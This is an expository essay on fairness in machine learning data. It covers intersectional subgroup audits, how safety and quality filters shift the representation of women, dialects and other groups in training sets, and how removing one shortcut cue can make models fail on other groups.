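*Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (Molina and Loiseau, 2022) shows that single-attribute gaps are enough to calculate subgroup gaps if the attributes are independent of each other, both in the whole population and among people who get the same decision. The ratios between acceptance rates then multiply. If women's acceptance rate is 80% of men's and Black applicants' rate is 80% of white applicants', Black women's rate is 64% of white men's. An auditor who accepts ratios of 80% or higher would pass the system on both attributes, even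 though the ratio for Black women is well below that threshold.

In the table, race and sex are independent among the applicants but not among those accepted, since all the accepted men are Black and all the accepted women are white. The single-attribute gaps therefore give no information about the subgroups. Molina and Loiseau say that real data almost never meet their conditions exactly, so they also derive looser bounds that depend on how far the attributes are from independence.

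### Searching for the subgroup

The obvious solution, checking every subgroup, is easy with two attributes but hard with the 10 to 20 that laws and policies often protect. Ten attributes with two values each produce 1,024 subgroups, and 20 produce more than a million. Most data sets would have few or no people in many of these subgroups.

Kearns and colleagues deal with small subgroups by taking their size into account. For statistical parity, they measure the unfairness to a subgroup as

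subgroup's share of the population × |subgroup's acceptance rate − overall acceptance rate|

The measure is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for Black women in the table and 0.5 × 0 = 0 for women as a whole. Multiplying by subgroup size makes the measure possible to estimate, because a subgroup too small to measure accurately also gets little weight. With this measure, the amount of data an auditor needs grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of subgroups grows exponentially.

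When disparities are weighted by subgroup size, a subgroup making up 1% of the population could have an acceptance rate of zero, against 50% overall, and score only 0.005. Molina and Loiseau object that this fails to protect minorities. They prefer to compare the best-treated and worst-treated subgroups regardless of size, but that is very hard to estimate. One common way to fill in missing data is to assume that people in a subgroup with no data are equally likely to get each decision. The audit will then miss the worst-treated subgroup if that subgroup has no data.

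They also concede that guaranteeing fairness to every tiny subgroup may not always be worthwhile, and offer a compromise that limits the chance of a large gap between two people's subgroups. I don't think statistics alone can settle this disagreement, since it is partly about how much very small groups should count.

Even with enough data, an auditor has to find the mistreated subgroup. Kearns and colleagues proved that this is about as hard as the well-known machine learning problem of finding a rule that predicts labels somewhat better than chance when there may be no rule that fits them perfectly. The two problems are linked because if a system treats a subgroup differently, membership of that subgroup helps to predict the system's decisions. In the table, guessing "rejected" for Black women and "accepted" for everyone else is right 75% of the time, while a guess that ignores race and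 sex is right only half the time.

In the worst case, no efficient method can find the subgroups that a model treats unequally, even simple ones defined by combinations of attributes. In practice, ordinary learning methods such as logistic regression often work well, so auditors can use them to search, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a subgroup. Auditors also cannot demand equal treatment for every conceivable subgroup, because the people a model gets wrong are themselves a subgroup, and any imperfect model would fail.

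According to *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), recent bias audits mostly ignore combinations of attributes.

### How often separate corrections fail subgroups

The classifier in the table is an invented, extreme example. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested whether ordinary methods produce anything similar. They trained models on four data sets about crime rates, law students, school performance and income. They first equalized false positive rates for each protected attribute separately, then searched for subgroups with unequal rates. For comparison, they trained other models to equalize the rates across subgroups directly.

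The separate corrections left much more subgroup unfairness than the direct method on three of the four data sets, and did about as well on the fourth, the law school data. The number of protected attributes doesn't explain why the law school data differed, since the income data had even fewer and still showed a large gap.

Still, on every data set except the school performance one, reducing the gaps for single attributes also reduced subgroup unfairness, though by less than the direct method did. The school performance data covered only 396 students, and all the results were measured on the models' training data, so the exact figures may not hold for new people.

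A larger hospital study also found that separate corrections helped. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) predicted which emergency patients would be admitted, using about 160,000 visits to one Boston hospital and 22,000 to another. They measured calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual admission rates, and averaged it over subgroups defined by race, ethnicity and gender.

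| | Larger data set | Smaller data set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| Each attribute corrected separately | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Subgroups corrected directly | 0.065 | 0.080 |

Separate corrections achieved half of the available improvement at the first hospital and about four fifths at the second. Overall accuracy barely changed. But an average over subgroups can improve even if one of them gets worse, and Lett and colleagues left out subgroups that made up less than 0.1% of the population.

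Both studies corrected the training procedure or the model's outputs, so they are only indirect evidence about rebalancing data. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) presents a toolkit for testing 12 correction techniques on subgroups, including reweighting, SMOTE and relabelling. On synthetic data with a known bias, a technique designed for that bias generally reduced the subgroup gaps it targeted. Results were much less consistent for predicting strokes in real patients with an irregular heartbeat. Some combinations of techniques improved both fairness and accuracy, while others did nothing or made matters worse.

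It seems that separate corrections often help subgroups somewhat, and outright harm is less common than the invented examples might suggest.

### Models that learn from combinations

The same problem arises with the content of pictures. A data set can contain equal numbers of men and women for every object and still link gender strongly to certain pairs of objects. In imSitu, a collection of labelled photographs of people doing things, men outnumber women in pictures of unloading and in pictures taken indoors. But women outnumber men in pictures of people unloading things indoors, which often include laundry or dishes.

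This example comes from *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2023), a study of bias amplification, which occurs when an association is stronger in a model's predictions than in its training data. Earlier measures covered one attribute at a time, and the study extends them to combinations of attributes.

The first test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Zhao and colleagues assigned half the digits to group 0 and half to group 1, then colored some of the corner pixels white. They arranged the images so that, for each corner, half of those with a white pixel belonged to group 1. The combinations were not balanced:

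| White corners | Group 1's share in the training data | Group 1's share in the predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top left and bottom left | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Top left and top right | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Bottom left and top right | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| All three | 0.94 | 1.00 |

A pair can be at 0.8 while each of its pixels is at 0.5 because the other images with either pixel belong mostly to group 0. The neural network learned the skew in these pairs and amplified it. The single-attribute measures were zero, so a developer relying on them would have concluded there was no amplification.

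Zhao and colleagues then balanced three real collections: imSitu, COCO (photographs of everyday scenes) and CelebA (celebrities' faces). They duplicated images until every object, activity or facial trait was about equally common among women and men in COCO and imSitu, and across three hair colors in CelebA. The table shows how much the associations in the predictions differed from those in the balanced training data, on a scale where 100 is the largest possible change in a group's share. Increases and decreases can cancel out in the signed columns but not in the absolute columns, which count both as positive.

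| | Single attributes, signed | Single attributes, absolute | Including combinations, signed | Including combinations, absolute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO | −1.9 | 5.5 | −16.3 | 21.9 |
| imSitu | 0.3 | 1.3 | −2.4 | 9.4 |
| CelebA | 0.6 | 27.4 | −8.4 | 23.1 |

The usual measure, in the first column, shows almost no change. For COCO and imSitu, the changes are much larger when combinations of attributes are included. For CelebA, however, when increases and decreases don't cancel out, single attributes change by more than the average over all combinations.

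The word "amplification" doesn't quite fit the negative numbers, which mean that the models, on average, weakened the associations involving combinations. For COCO, only about 2.8 of the 21.9 points came from associations that got stronger. Zhao and colleagues count changes in both directions as harmful, because a model that predicts too few women typing, for example, can make women less visible. That is reasonable, but it means a high score does not show that a model exaggerated stereotypes.

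Some of the changes may also be noise. The largest change in COCO was for pictures containing both a bus and a banana, where the score moved by the full 100 points. There are probably very few such pictures, and the measure weights every combination equally, however rare.

The last experiment tested five ways of reducing bias on the original, unbalanced collections. These are the absolute scores including combinations, so lower is better:

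| Method | COCO | imSitu | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 14.5 | 37.5 | 17.5 |
| Duplicating images to balance single attributes | 14.0 | 35.8 | 19.2 |
| Selecting a smaller, more balanced set of images | 17.2 | 16.2 | 27.4 |
| Adjusting predictions to match the training data | 14.9 | 35.4 | 38.8 |
| Training the model to hide group membership | 17.1 | 38.7 | 27.4 |
| Learning each attribute separately for each group | 12.6 | 37.5 | 18.7 |

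On COCO, selecting a smaller set of images gave the best result on the usual single-attribute measure, moving it from −0.6 to 0.3, but raised the score that includes combinations of attributes from 14.5 to 17.2, where higher is worse. So a correction can look successful on single attributes and still make the combinations worse. The smaller set also made the COCO model less accurate, which may account for part of its higher score. On imSitu, the same method more than halved the score that includes combinations. On CelebA, all five methods gave higher scores than no correction, although some of the differences were small.

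The methods that change the data can't simply balance every combination instead. The 52 kinds of object used in the COCO analysis could form more than four quadrillion combinations. Most never occur, and many of those that do are rare. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024) points out that resampling also requires labels. If nobody has recorded whether the people in the pictures are indoors, a developer can't balance that attribute or any combination that includes it.

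## Content filters that remove some people more than others

A filter for violent or sexual content doesn't use labels for gender or race, but it changes the balance between groups if it removes a larger proportion of one group's examples than of another's. This has the same effect as reweighting the data by group with weights that nobody chose.

### Survival rates act as weights

A group's survival rate, s(g), is the proportion of its examples that the filter keeps. If the group made up P(g) of the data before filtering, and the filter keeps a proportion s of the whole data set, then

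new share of g = P(g) × s(g) / s

A content filter multiplies each group's share of the data by s(g)/s, where s(g) is the fraction of that group's data that passes the filter and s is the fraction of all data that passes. A group's share therefore shrinks when its data passes less often than average.

Survival rates can differ because one group really does appear in more harmful content, or because the filter makes more mistakes on that group's harmless content. If h(g) is the proportion of the group's examples that are harmful,

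removal rate = h(g) × detection rate + [1 − h(g)] × false alarm rate

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of pictures of women and men, and 4% of the pictures of women and 1% of the pictures of men are sexual. A perfect filter would lower women's share from 50% to 49.2%. A more realistic filter might catch all the sexual pictures but also remove 10% of the harmless pictures of women and 5% of the harmless pictures of men. It would remove 13.6% of the pictures of women and 6.0% of the pictures of men, and women's share would fall to 47.9%. The false alarms cause nearly two thirds of that drop, because almost all the pictures are harmless.

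The two causes can be hard to separate in real data. If photographers show women in swimwear more often than men, a cautious filter will wrongly remove more pictures of women. These removals are classifier errors, but they come from a real difference in the pictures.

A filter that removes few images can't change a large group's share by much. *MONET* (2026) describes a collection of 118.6 million images that its developers filtered with several classifiers for sexual content. They dropped an image if any classifier flagged it, accepting some false alarms to miss fewer sexual images. All the safety steps together removed 2.1% of the images. Even if women were in half the images and in every image removed, their share would fall only to 48.9%, but a group in 1% of the images could disappear completely.

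### The DALL·E 2 filters

OpenAI trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images, starting with a few hundred positive and negative examples of each category and adding human labels for images that were difficult to classify. It then set the thresholds to favor recall (the share of harmful images that are removed) over precision (the share of removed images that are harmful). It reasoned that developers can always teach a model new things later with more data, but that making a model forget is much harder. The filters removed roughly 5% of a data set of hundreds of millions of images, and most of the removed images did not violate the company's content policy.

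To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full data drew more men than women, and the model trained on the filtered data drew almost exclusively men.

The filters used only the images, so the captions gave a separate measure of their effect. OpenAI counted keywords in the captions before and after filtering and found that the frequency of "woman" had dropped by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. These figures are close to those in the invented example above, though other combinations of real differences and errors would produce them too. OpenAI suspected that its data showed women in more sexualized contexts and that its classifiers were biased despite efforts to prevent this, but it did not estimate how much each contributed.

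### Why one prompt can shift more than the data

If the data started with equal numbers of women and men, those removal rates would change the split only to about 48/52 (86/(86 + 94) is 48%). That seems far too little to explain the pictures of CEOs. If women were in 20% of the CEO pictures in the training data, the average removal rates would reduce that share to 18.6%. To reduce it to 2%, the filters would have had to remove more than 90% of the pictures of female CEOs, which is hard to believe because they were meant to remove sex and violence.

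Part of the answer may be that a prompt does not draw evenly on all the training data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2024) compared images generated by Stable Diffusion with its training images for 62 occupations. Women were in 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones. The prompts did not mention gender, but captions in the training data sometimes did, and were more likely to when the gender was unexpected. Gender was mentioned in 68% of the captions for female mechanics, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Among training images of engineers whose captions did not mention gender, women were in 10%, the same as in the generated images.

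Across all the occupations, the generated images were on average 12.6 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training images. Leaving out captions that mentioned gender reduced this difference to 8.7 points. When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions as prompts, little of the difference remained.

A prompt like "a ceo" may therefore depend on a fairly small set of pictures that included few women even before filtering. The filters could have removed women from that set at a very different rate from the 14% average. But the mismatch between prompts and captions affects both versions of GLIDE, so it explains why the unfiltered version favored men but doesn't by itself explain why the filtered version favored them more.

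Guidance, a technique many image generators use, could also play a role. It makes pictures fit the prompt better but also makes them less varied, which can exaggerate a majority that the model has learned. OpenAI chose "a ceo" as an illustration and did not say how many pictures it generated, so this may be one of the more extreme prompts, and chance may have affected the result. I think the keyword counts are a more reliable measure of what the filters did to the data, and the CEO result is a warning that a small overall shift can hide large shifts for particular prompts.

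### Giving the surviving images more weight

OpenAI repaired the balance without deciding in advance which groups to correct:

1. It took equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered data sets and trained a classifier to predict which set an image came from.
2. For each image in the filtered set, the classifier estimated P(unfiltered | image), the probability that an image like this one came from the unfiltered set.
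3. Each image got the weight P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image). If the first probability is 0.8, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

The ratio estimates how common this kind of image is in the unfiltered data compared with the filtered data. In the earlier example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered images and a third of the filtered ones, so each dog image gets a weight of 1.5. Each cat image gets 0.75, so a dog image again counts twice as much as a cat image.

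This works only if the classifier is fairly weak. OpenAI used a simple linear model on top of a small version of CLIP, because a more powerful classifier might have learned the exact rule that the filters applied. Suppose the filters keep 95% of the data and a classifier learns their rule perfectly. The images it could single out have all been removed, so every remaining image gets the same weight of 0.95, and the balance of the data stays the same. A weaker classifier picks up broad categories instead. If it detects that pictures of women in general have become rarer, it gives more weight to the ones that remain. To undo the gap between the two keywords, images captioned "woman" would need about 9% more weight on average than images captioned "man", since 0.94/0.86 is 1.09.

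Weighting the training data brought the frequencies of both words to within about 1% of their original values, one slightly below and the other slightly above. It also reduced the change for most of the other keywords that OpenAI checked. For the generated images, OpenAI reported only that a model fine-tuned with the weights behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the biased examples the company had already found.

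Reweighting aims to match the unfiltered data, including its biases, so a model that succeeds will still draw more male than female CEOs. (OpenAI later added a separate technique to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people more diverse.) Reweighting also can't restore subjects that the filters removed. If the filters removed nearly all pictures of breastfeeding, for instance, extra weight on other pictures of women would make up for the lower number of women but not for the missing subject.

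### Looser filters for DALL·E 3

For its next image generator, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for especially important categories, such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. This gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women. The system card gives no before-and-after figures, so it is hard to say how much the change helped.

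Filtering the training data less makes it more important to catch problems later. DALL·E 3 also had blocklists, refusals by ChatGPT, and classifiers that checked finished images. An early version sometimes produced suggestive pictures from harmless prompts, such as one about a picnic, and OpenAI found this especially common in images of women. Looser filters may have contributed, though OpenAI does not say so. On a set of prompts designed to provoke such pictures, the rate had fallen to 0.7% by launch.

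By default, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, female and young. OpenAI says DALL·E 2 had similar biases, so this is not clearly an overcorrection caused by DALL·E 3's looser filters. Testing a single prompt can also be misleading, because a model can draw too many women overall and still draw mostly men as CEOs.

### Blocklists for text

C4, a 2019 collection of web text for training language models, left out every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to clusters of largely sexual content.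 Other clusters were about medicine, science, law or politics.

To see whose writing the list removed, Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and census data to recognize varieties of English. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of pages in white-aligned English. This cut the ratio of African American English pages to white-aligned English pages by more than a third.

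African American English was extremely rare even before the word list removed pages. It makes up 0.07% of the pages in C4, and the removal rates imply that it would have made up about 0.11% without the list. Most of the shortage came from the other steps in building the collection, from the web itself, or from the model failing to recognize the dialect. The 42% removal rate may also be somewhat inflated, because a model trained on tweets could partly rely on swear words or reclaimed slurs to identify the dialect, and the list removes pages containing those words.

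Among pages that mentioned an identity group, the list was most likely to remove those that mentioned sexual orientation. In a manual check of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage. So the list removed a good deal of harmless text about gay people, but most of the pages in this small sample were the kind it was meant to remove.

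### Harm filters and quality filters can pull in opposite directions

A broader comparison comes from Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*. They applied seven filters to five samples of web text from August 2024, each with about 100,000 documents, and used Wikipedia and related databases to find the gender and origin of the people mentioned. "Post-colonial" here roughly means people from formerly colonized countries, together with minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed:

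| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The C4 word list | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Profanity-check | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
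| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

The first five filters target harmful content, and they generally removed women more often than men, although the difference for Perspective is tiny. Stranisci and Hardmeier describe this as a systematic increase in women's underrepresentation, but the effect on the totals is small. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the C4 word list, which has the largest effect of the five.

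The last two filters target quality by keeping documents that resemble a reference collection. They removed men more often than women, and their effect is much larger than that of the harm filters. The Reddit-based filter raises women's share of the mentions to 24.7%. A developer who used both kinds of filter could easily end up with a larger share of women than in the raw data, even though every harm filter in the pipeline had lowered it. These figures only cover people famous enough to have an entry in the databases, and they don't measure how the remaining text describes them.

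Some of the difference between women and men comes from the data. Among Western women, the harm filters removed pornographic actors more often than any other occupation, although it was not one of these women's most common occupations overall. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such content is not necessarily bad.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit that includes three of the same filters and also covers transgender people. It looks only at sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Of these, the C4 word list flagged 77% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). It flagged 61% of the sentences mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. Because of how the sentences were selected, these percentages are not removal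 rates for ordinary text, and the lower figure for men could partly mean that other filters had flagged more of the sentences about men. The list of slurs had the opposite pattern, flagging 3.5% of the sentences about transgender people and 5.7% of those about cisgender people.

Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. For example, a toxicity classifier had flagged a harmless sentence about how doctors examine warts. The result suggests that false alarms are common, but 88.5% is not a good estimate of their rate, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

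### What counts as good English

Quality filters can also remove writing by people in some occupations and regions more than others. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites with a page describing their creators, and tested ten filters for quality or for English on another page from each site. It did not study race or gender, since few people state these on the pages describing them.

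One filter imitated the classifier that OpenAI had used for its language model GPT-3. When Lucy and colleagues used it to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, 33% of the pages from home inspectors' sites were removed. Pages from game developers and journalists were among the highest scoring. The scores seem to have depended on subject matter as much as on writing, because the filter's reference collection contained plenty of news and entertainment and presumably little about inspecting houses.

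The English filters often gave low scores to pages from Asia. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some low scores were errors, because the filters sometimes misidentified English as another language when a page contained many foreign names. Other pages scored low because they did include Chinese text alongside the English, and the filters evaluated each page as a whole. Subject matter also explained part of the regional difference, but Asian pages still scored lower after Lucy and colleagues controlled for it.

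### Filtering pictures by their captions

Many image collections keep only pictures that CLIP scores as a good match for their captions. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million captioned pictures from CommonPool, a public collection, and kept the 30% with the best scores. They then used Amazon's face-analysis software to estimate gender in about 11,000 pictures that each showed one face.

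Filtering reduced women's share of the pictures from 41% to 38%. About 25% of the pictures of women passed the filter, compared with 29% of the pictures of men, and a second way of estimating gender gave nearly the same rates. The relative difference between these rates is bigger than the one between "woman" and "man" in OpenAI's captions, even though this filter did not target sexual content.

Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" to mean that groups with few pictures also lose a larger proportion of them. Several of their results fit this description. Above the age of 20, women had fewer pictures and lower survival rates than men, while below 20 the pattern was reversed. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" survived less often than captions with other identity words, and so did captions in most non-Western languages. But the results for race don't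 fit very well. White people were in about two thirds of the pictures, yet pictures of Black people had the highest survival rate and pictures of Asian people the lowest.

Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions, so any filter that rewards accurate descriptions would keep more of their images, even if it did not react to the people themselves. The language results are unsurprising, since CLIP learned mainly from English.

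Some evidence suggests that this kind of filtering affects the models trained on the data. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, tested 131 versions of CLIP for links between groups of people and pleasant or unpleasant concepts. The choice of training data predicted these biases better than the model's design did, and models trained on data sets with more sophisticated quality filters tended to have stronger biases. The data sets also differed in many other ways, so the filters may not have caused this correlation. The tests also included harmless associations, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects, which a better model might be expected to learn.

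### The case for filtering

Developers still have good reason to filter out harmful content. When OpenAI prompted GLIDE for explicit or graphic content, the filtered version generally produced less of it. Leaving such content in the training data can be much worse than a skewed gender balance. As Hong and colleagues recount, a researcher found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of about 5 billion captioned images, and its creators took it down in December 2023. People have used models trained on such collections to make sexual images of children, and of real people without their consent, and have particularly targeted teenage girls. Unfiltered data can therefore harm women more than filtered data does, even if it includes more pictures of them.

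Existing filters also miss a lot. CommonPool had already been filtered for sexual content, but Hong and colleagues estimate that 6.3 to 7.2 million of its 12.8 billion captions are still sexually explicit, which they consider a lower bound. They argue that better classifiers alone will not solve the problem, because no classifier is guaranteed to find everything.

It makes sense to accept many false alarms when filtering out the worst material, especially since reweighting the remaining data can correct some of the imbalance. The argument is weaker for swear words and mild sexual content, where a missed example does less damage and the filters remove a lot of useful text.

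Some of the text that filters remove may be worth rewriting instead. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2026) found that removing toxic tweets distorted online discussion about as much as removing 4 of its 67 topics at random, largely because people often discuss certain topics in toxic language. Rephrasing the tweets with a language model made them less toxic and caused less distortion than removing them. The study was about moderating social media, so someone would still need to test whether rephrasing preserves the balance between groups in training data.

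## Models that switch to another cue when one is removed

A model can get the right answers in training by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. For example, some models for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied partly on hospital tags in the images and became much less accurate without the tags.

Models can also use protected attributes as shortcuts. If an employer used to favor men, a model trained on its hiring records can use sex to predict who gets hired. Reweighting the records can make sex useless for this prediction, but training still pushes the model toward anything else that reduces errors. If age also predicts who got hired, a model trained on the reweighted records may depend more on age.

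### City cars and country cars

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named this problem after the arcade game in which a player hits one mole and another pops up. To measure it, they built a set of pictures called UrbanCars. Each picture has a car in the middle, a background, and a smaller object on the right. The model has to tell city cars (such as sedans) from country cars (such as trucks).

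In the training data, 95% of city cars have a city background, such as an alley, and 95% have a city object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars usually appear on forest or field roads and with animals such as cows. Among cars of the same type, the background and object are independent, so both match the car in 90.25% of pictures and neither does in 0.25%.

The table shows accuracy on this mix of pictures and how many percentage points it drops when one or both cues are misleading. A negative drop means accuracy went up.

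| Training method | Accuracy on the usual mix | Drop, background misleading | Drop, object misleading | Drop, both misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Subsampling, background labels | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| GroupDRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Subsampling, object labels | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
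| GroupDRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Subsampling, both labels | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

GroupDRO gives more weight during training to the groups on which the model does worst. Subsampling, a form of resampling, drops pictures until the groups are equal in size. Subsampling by background makes the background useless as a cue, but the object still matches the car 95% of the time, and the drop in accuracy from a misleading object triples. The loss of data may explain part of this, since only about 800 of the 8,000 training pictures remain. But the drop also more than doubles with GroupDRO, which uses all the pictures.

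Li and colleagues tried four methods with labels for one cue at a time, and in all eight cases the model did worse when the other cue was misleading. All eight models were still more accurate than the uncorrected one on cars with two misleading cues. Labels for both cues prevented the switch, but subsampling then left about 80 pictures, so its accuracy was low.

Some methods try to avoid using labels for the cues. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples that the first got wrong. The results depended on how long the first model trained. After one pass through the data, the first model had mostly learned the background, and JTT cut the background drop to 8.1 points but raised the object drop to 13.3. After two passes, the first model had learned more about the objects, and the background drop was 23.3 points and the object drop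 was 5.3.

UrbanCars is artificial, and the evidence from ordinary pictures is weaker. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to all the test pictures cut one model's overall accuracy from 76% to 49%, but made it better at recognizing cartons. When Li and colleagues trained a model to rely less on texture, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, up from 30. The six-point difference amounts to three pictures, because ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons. Most of the other increases on ImageNet were small too.

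Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, edits each known shortcut in the training pictures, for example by swapping the background. It trains a separate final layer of the network on each kind of edited picture, and another classifier to estimate which kind a new picture resembles. That estimate sets the weight of each final layer. On UrbanCars, the three drops fell to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with 96.7% accuracy on the usual mix. The method doesn't need labels for every picture, but someone has to know which shortcuts exist.

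### When the weight on the other cue grows

Khani and Liang (2020) proved in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that a linear model can come to rely more on one shortcut when it loses another. In their example, the model has to predict the number 2 from three inputs, one genuine and two shortcuts, that all equal 1 in the training data. Any weights that add up to 2 fit the data, but the training method picks those with the smallest sum of squares, which gives each input a weight of 2/3. If the developer removes one shortcut, the weights on the genuine input and the remaining shortcut each rise to 1.

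Another test used a small neural network to predict whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick, with hair color and earrings as additional inputs. Removing hair color lowered the accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick from 37.0% to 33.3%. This effect is in the predicted direction but small.

Penalizing a model for using suspicious features can also backfire. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) analyzes penalties on the size of a model's weights. The lasso, a common penalty, pushes a model to use few features. If a shortcut is perfectly correlated with a genuine feature, the lasso may keep the shortcut and drop the genuine feature. Ridge regression, another penalty, shrinks the weight on the shortcut but can also shrink the weights on genuine features.

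### Loss of accidental support

A correction can hurt a group even if no other weight grows. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows this with a simple linear model. Each example has a label (+1 or −1), a core feature, which is what the task is about, and several shortcuts. Each feature points to the correct label with some probability p above one half, and the features are independent among examples with the same label.

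The salience of a feature measures how strongly it predicts the label:

salience = ln[p / (1 − p)]

A feature that is right half the time has a salience of 0, and one that is right 73% of the time has a salience of 1.0. If a logistic regression learns from unlimited data of this kind, its decisions follow a simple rule. Take a group of examples whose core feature points to the correct label and whose shortcuts all point the same ways. The group's margin is

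margin = core salience + saliences of shortcuts that point the right way − saliences of shortcuts that point the wrong way

The model classifies the group correctly only if the margin is above zero.

To remove a shortcut, the developer edits the training examples so that the shortcut appears at random, for instance by swapping backgrounds. The model then gives the shortcut a weight of zero, while the weights on the other features stay the same.

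Suppose the core has a salience of 1.0, cue A 0.6 and cue B 1.2. A cue is "reversed" if it points to the wrong label. These are the margins:

| Group | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither cue reversed | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Only A reversed | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Only B reversed | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Both reversed | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

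With nothing removed, the group with only B reversed has a margin of 1.0 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, so the model gets it right, but only because cue A happens to point the right way and helps the core outweigh B. Removing A lowers the margin to 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the model gets it wrong.

Removing a cue makes the model fail on a group it previously got right exactly when the cue pointed the right way for that group and the group's margin was above zero but no larger than the cue's salience. Here the margin of 0.4 is less than A's salience of 0.6, so the group fails. If A's salience had been 0.1, the margin would have been −0.1 from the start, and the model would already have been wrong on this group.

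Alavi also proves that removing a cue never makes the worst group worse, because all the remaining cues already count against that group. In the example, removing A improves that group's margin from −0.8 to −0.2, which is still below zero, so the removal fixes no group and breaks one. Removing B instead would fix every group, because the core would outweigh the only remaining cue. In general, every group is safe once the core's salience is greater than the combined salience of the remaining cues, and removing the most salient cues first is the quickest way to reach that point.

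"Relying more on another cue" is therefore slightly misleading. Removing A leaves B's weight unchanged, although B's share of the total salience rises from 43% to 55%. A developer who compared only the weights would find no change in B and could miss the harm. Alavi finds a similar rule for noiseless data, where the remaining weights can change only by a common factor.

The rule also applies to reweighting. If the features are independent among examples with the same label, Kamiran and Calders' weights for cue A and the label have the same effect as the edits. They break the link between cue A and the label and leave the other cues' links with the label intact.

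Editing risks accidentally changing the core while leaving the label the same. In the example with B removed, about 18% of the edits could contain this mistake before any group failed. With both cues removed, up to 50% could.

### How well the rule predicts real networks

Alavi first checked the rule on simulated data. It agreed with fitted logistic regressions in all but 0.39% of 7,680 cases, and the exceptions had margins close to zero. It also correctly predicted, 99.4% of the time, whether removing a cue would help or hurt a group. These simulations followed the model's assumptions, so they test the mathematics but not whether real data behave this way. When Alavi edited only half of the training examples, the removed cues kept some weight and only 35% of the predicted harms occurred.

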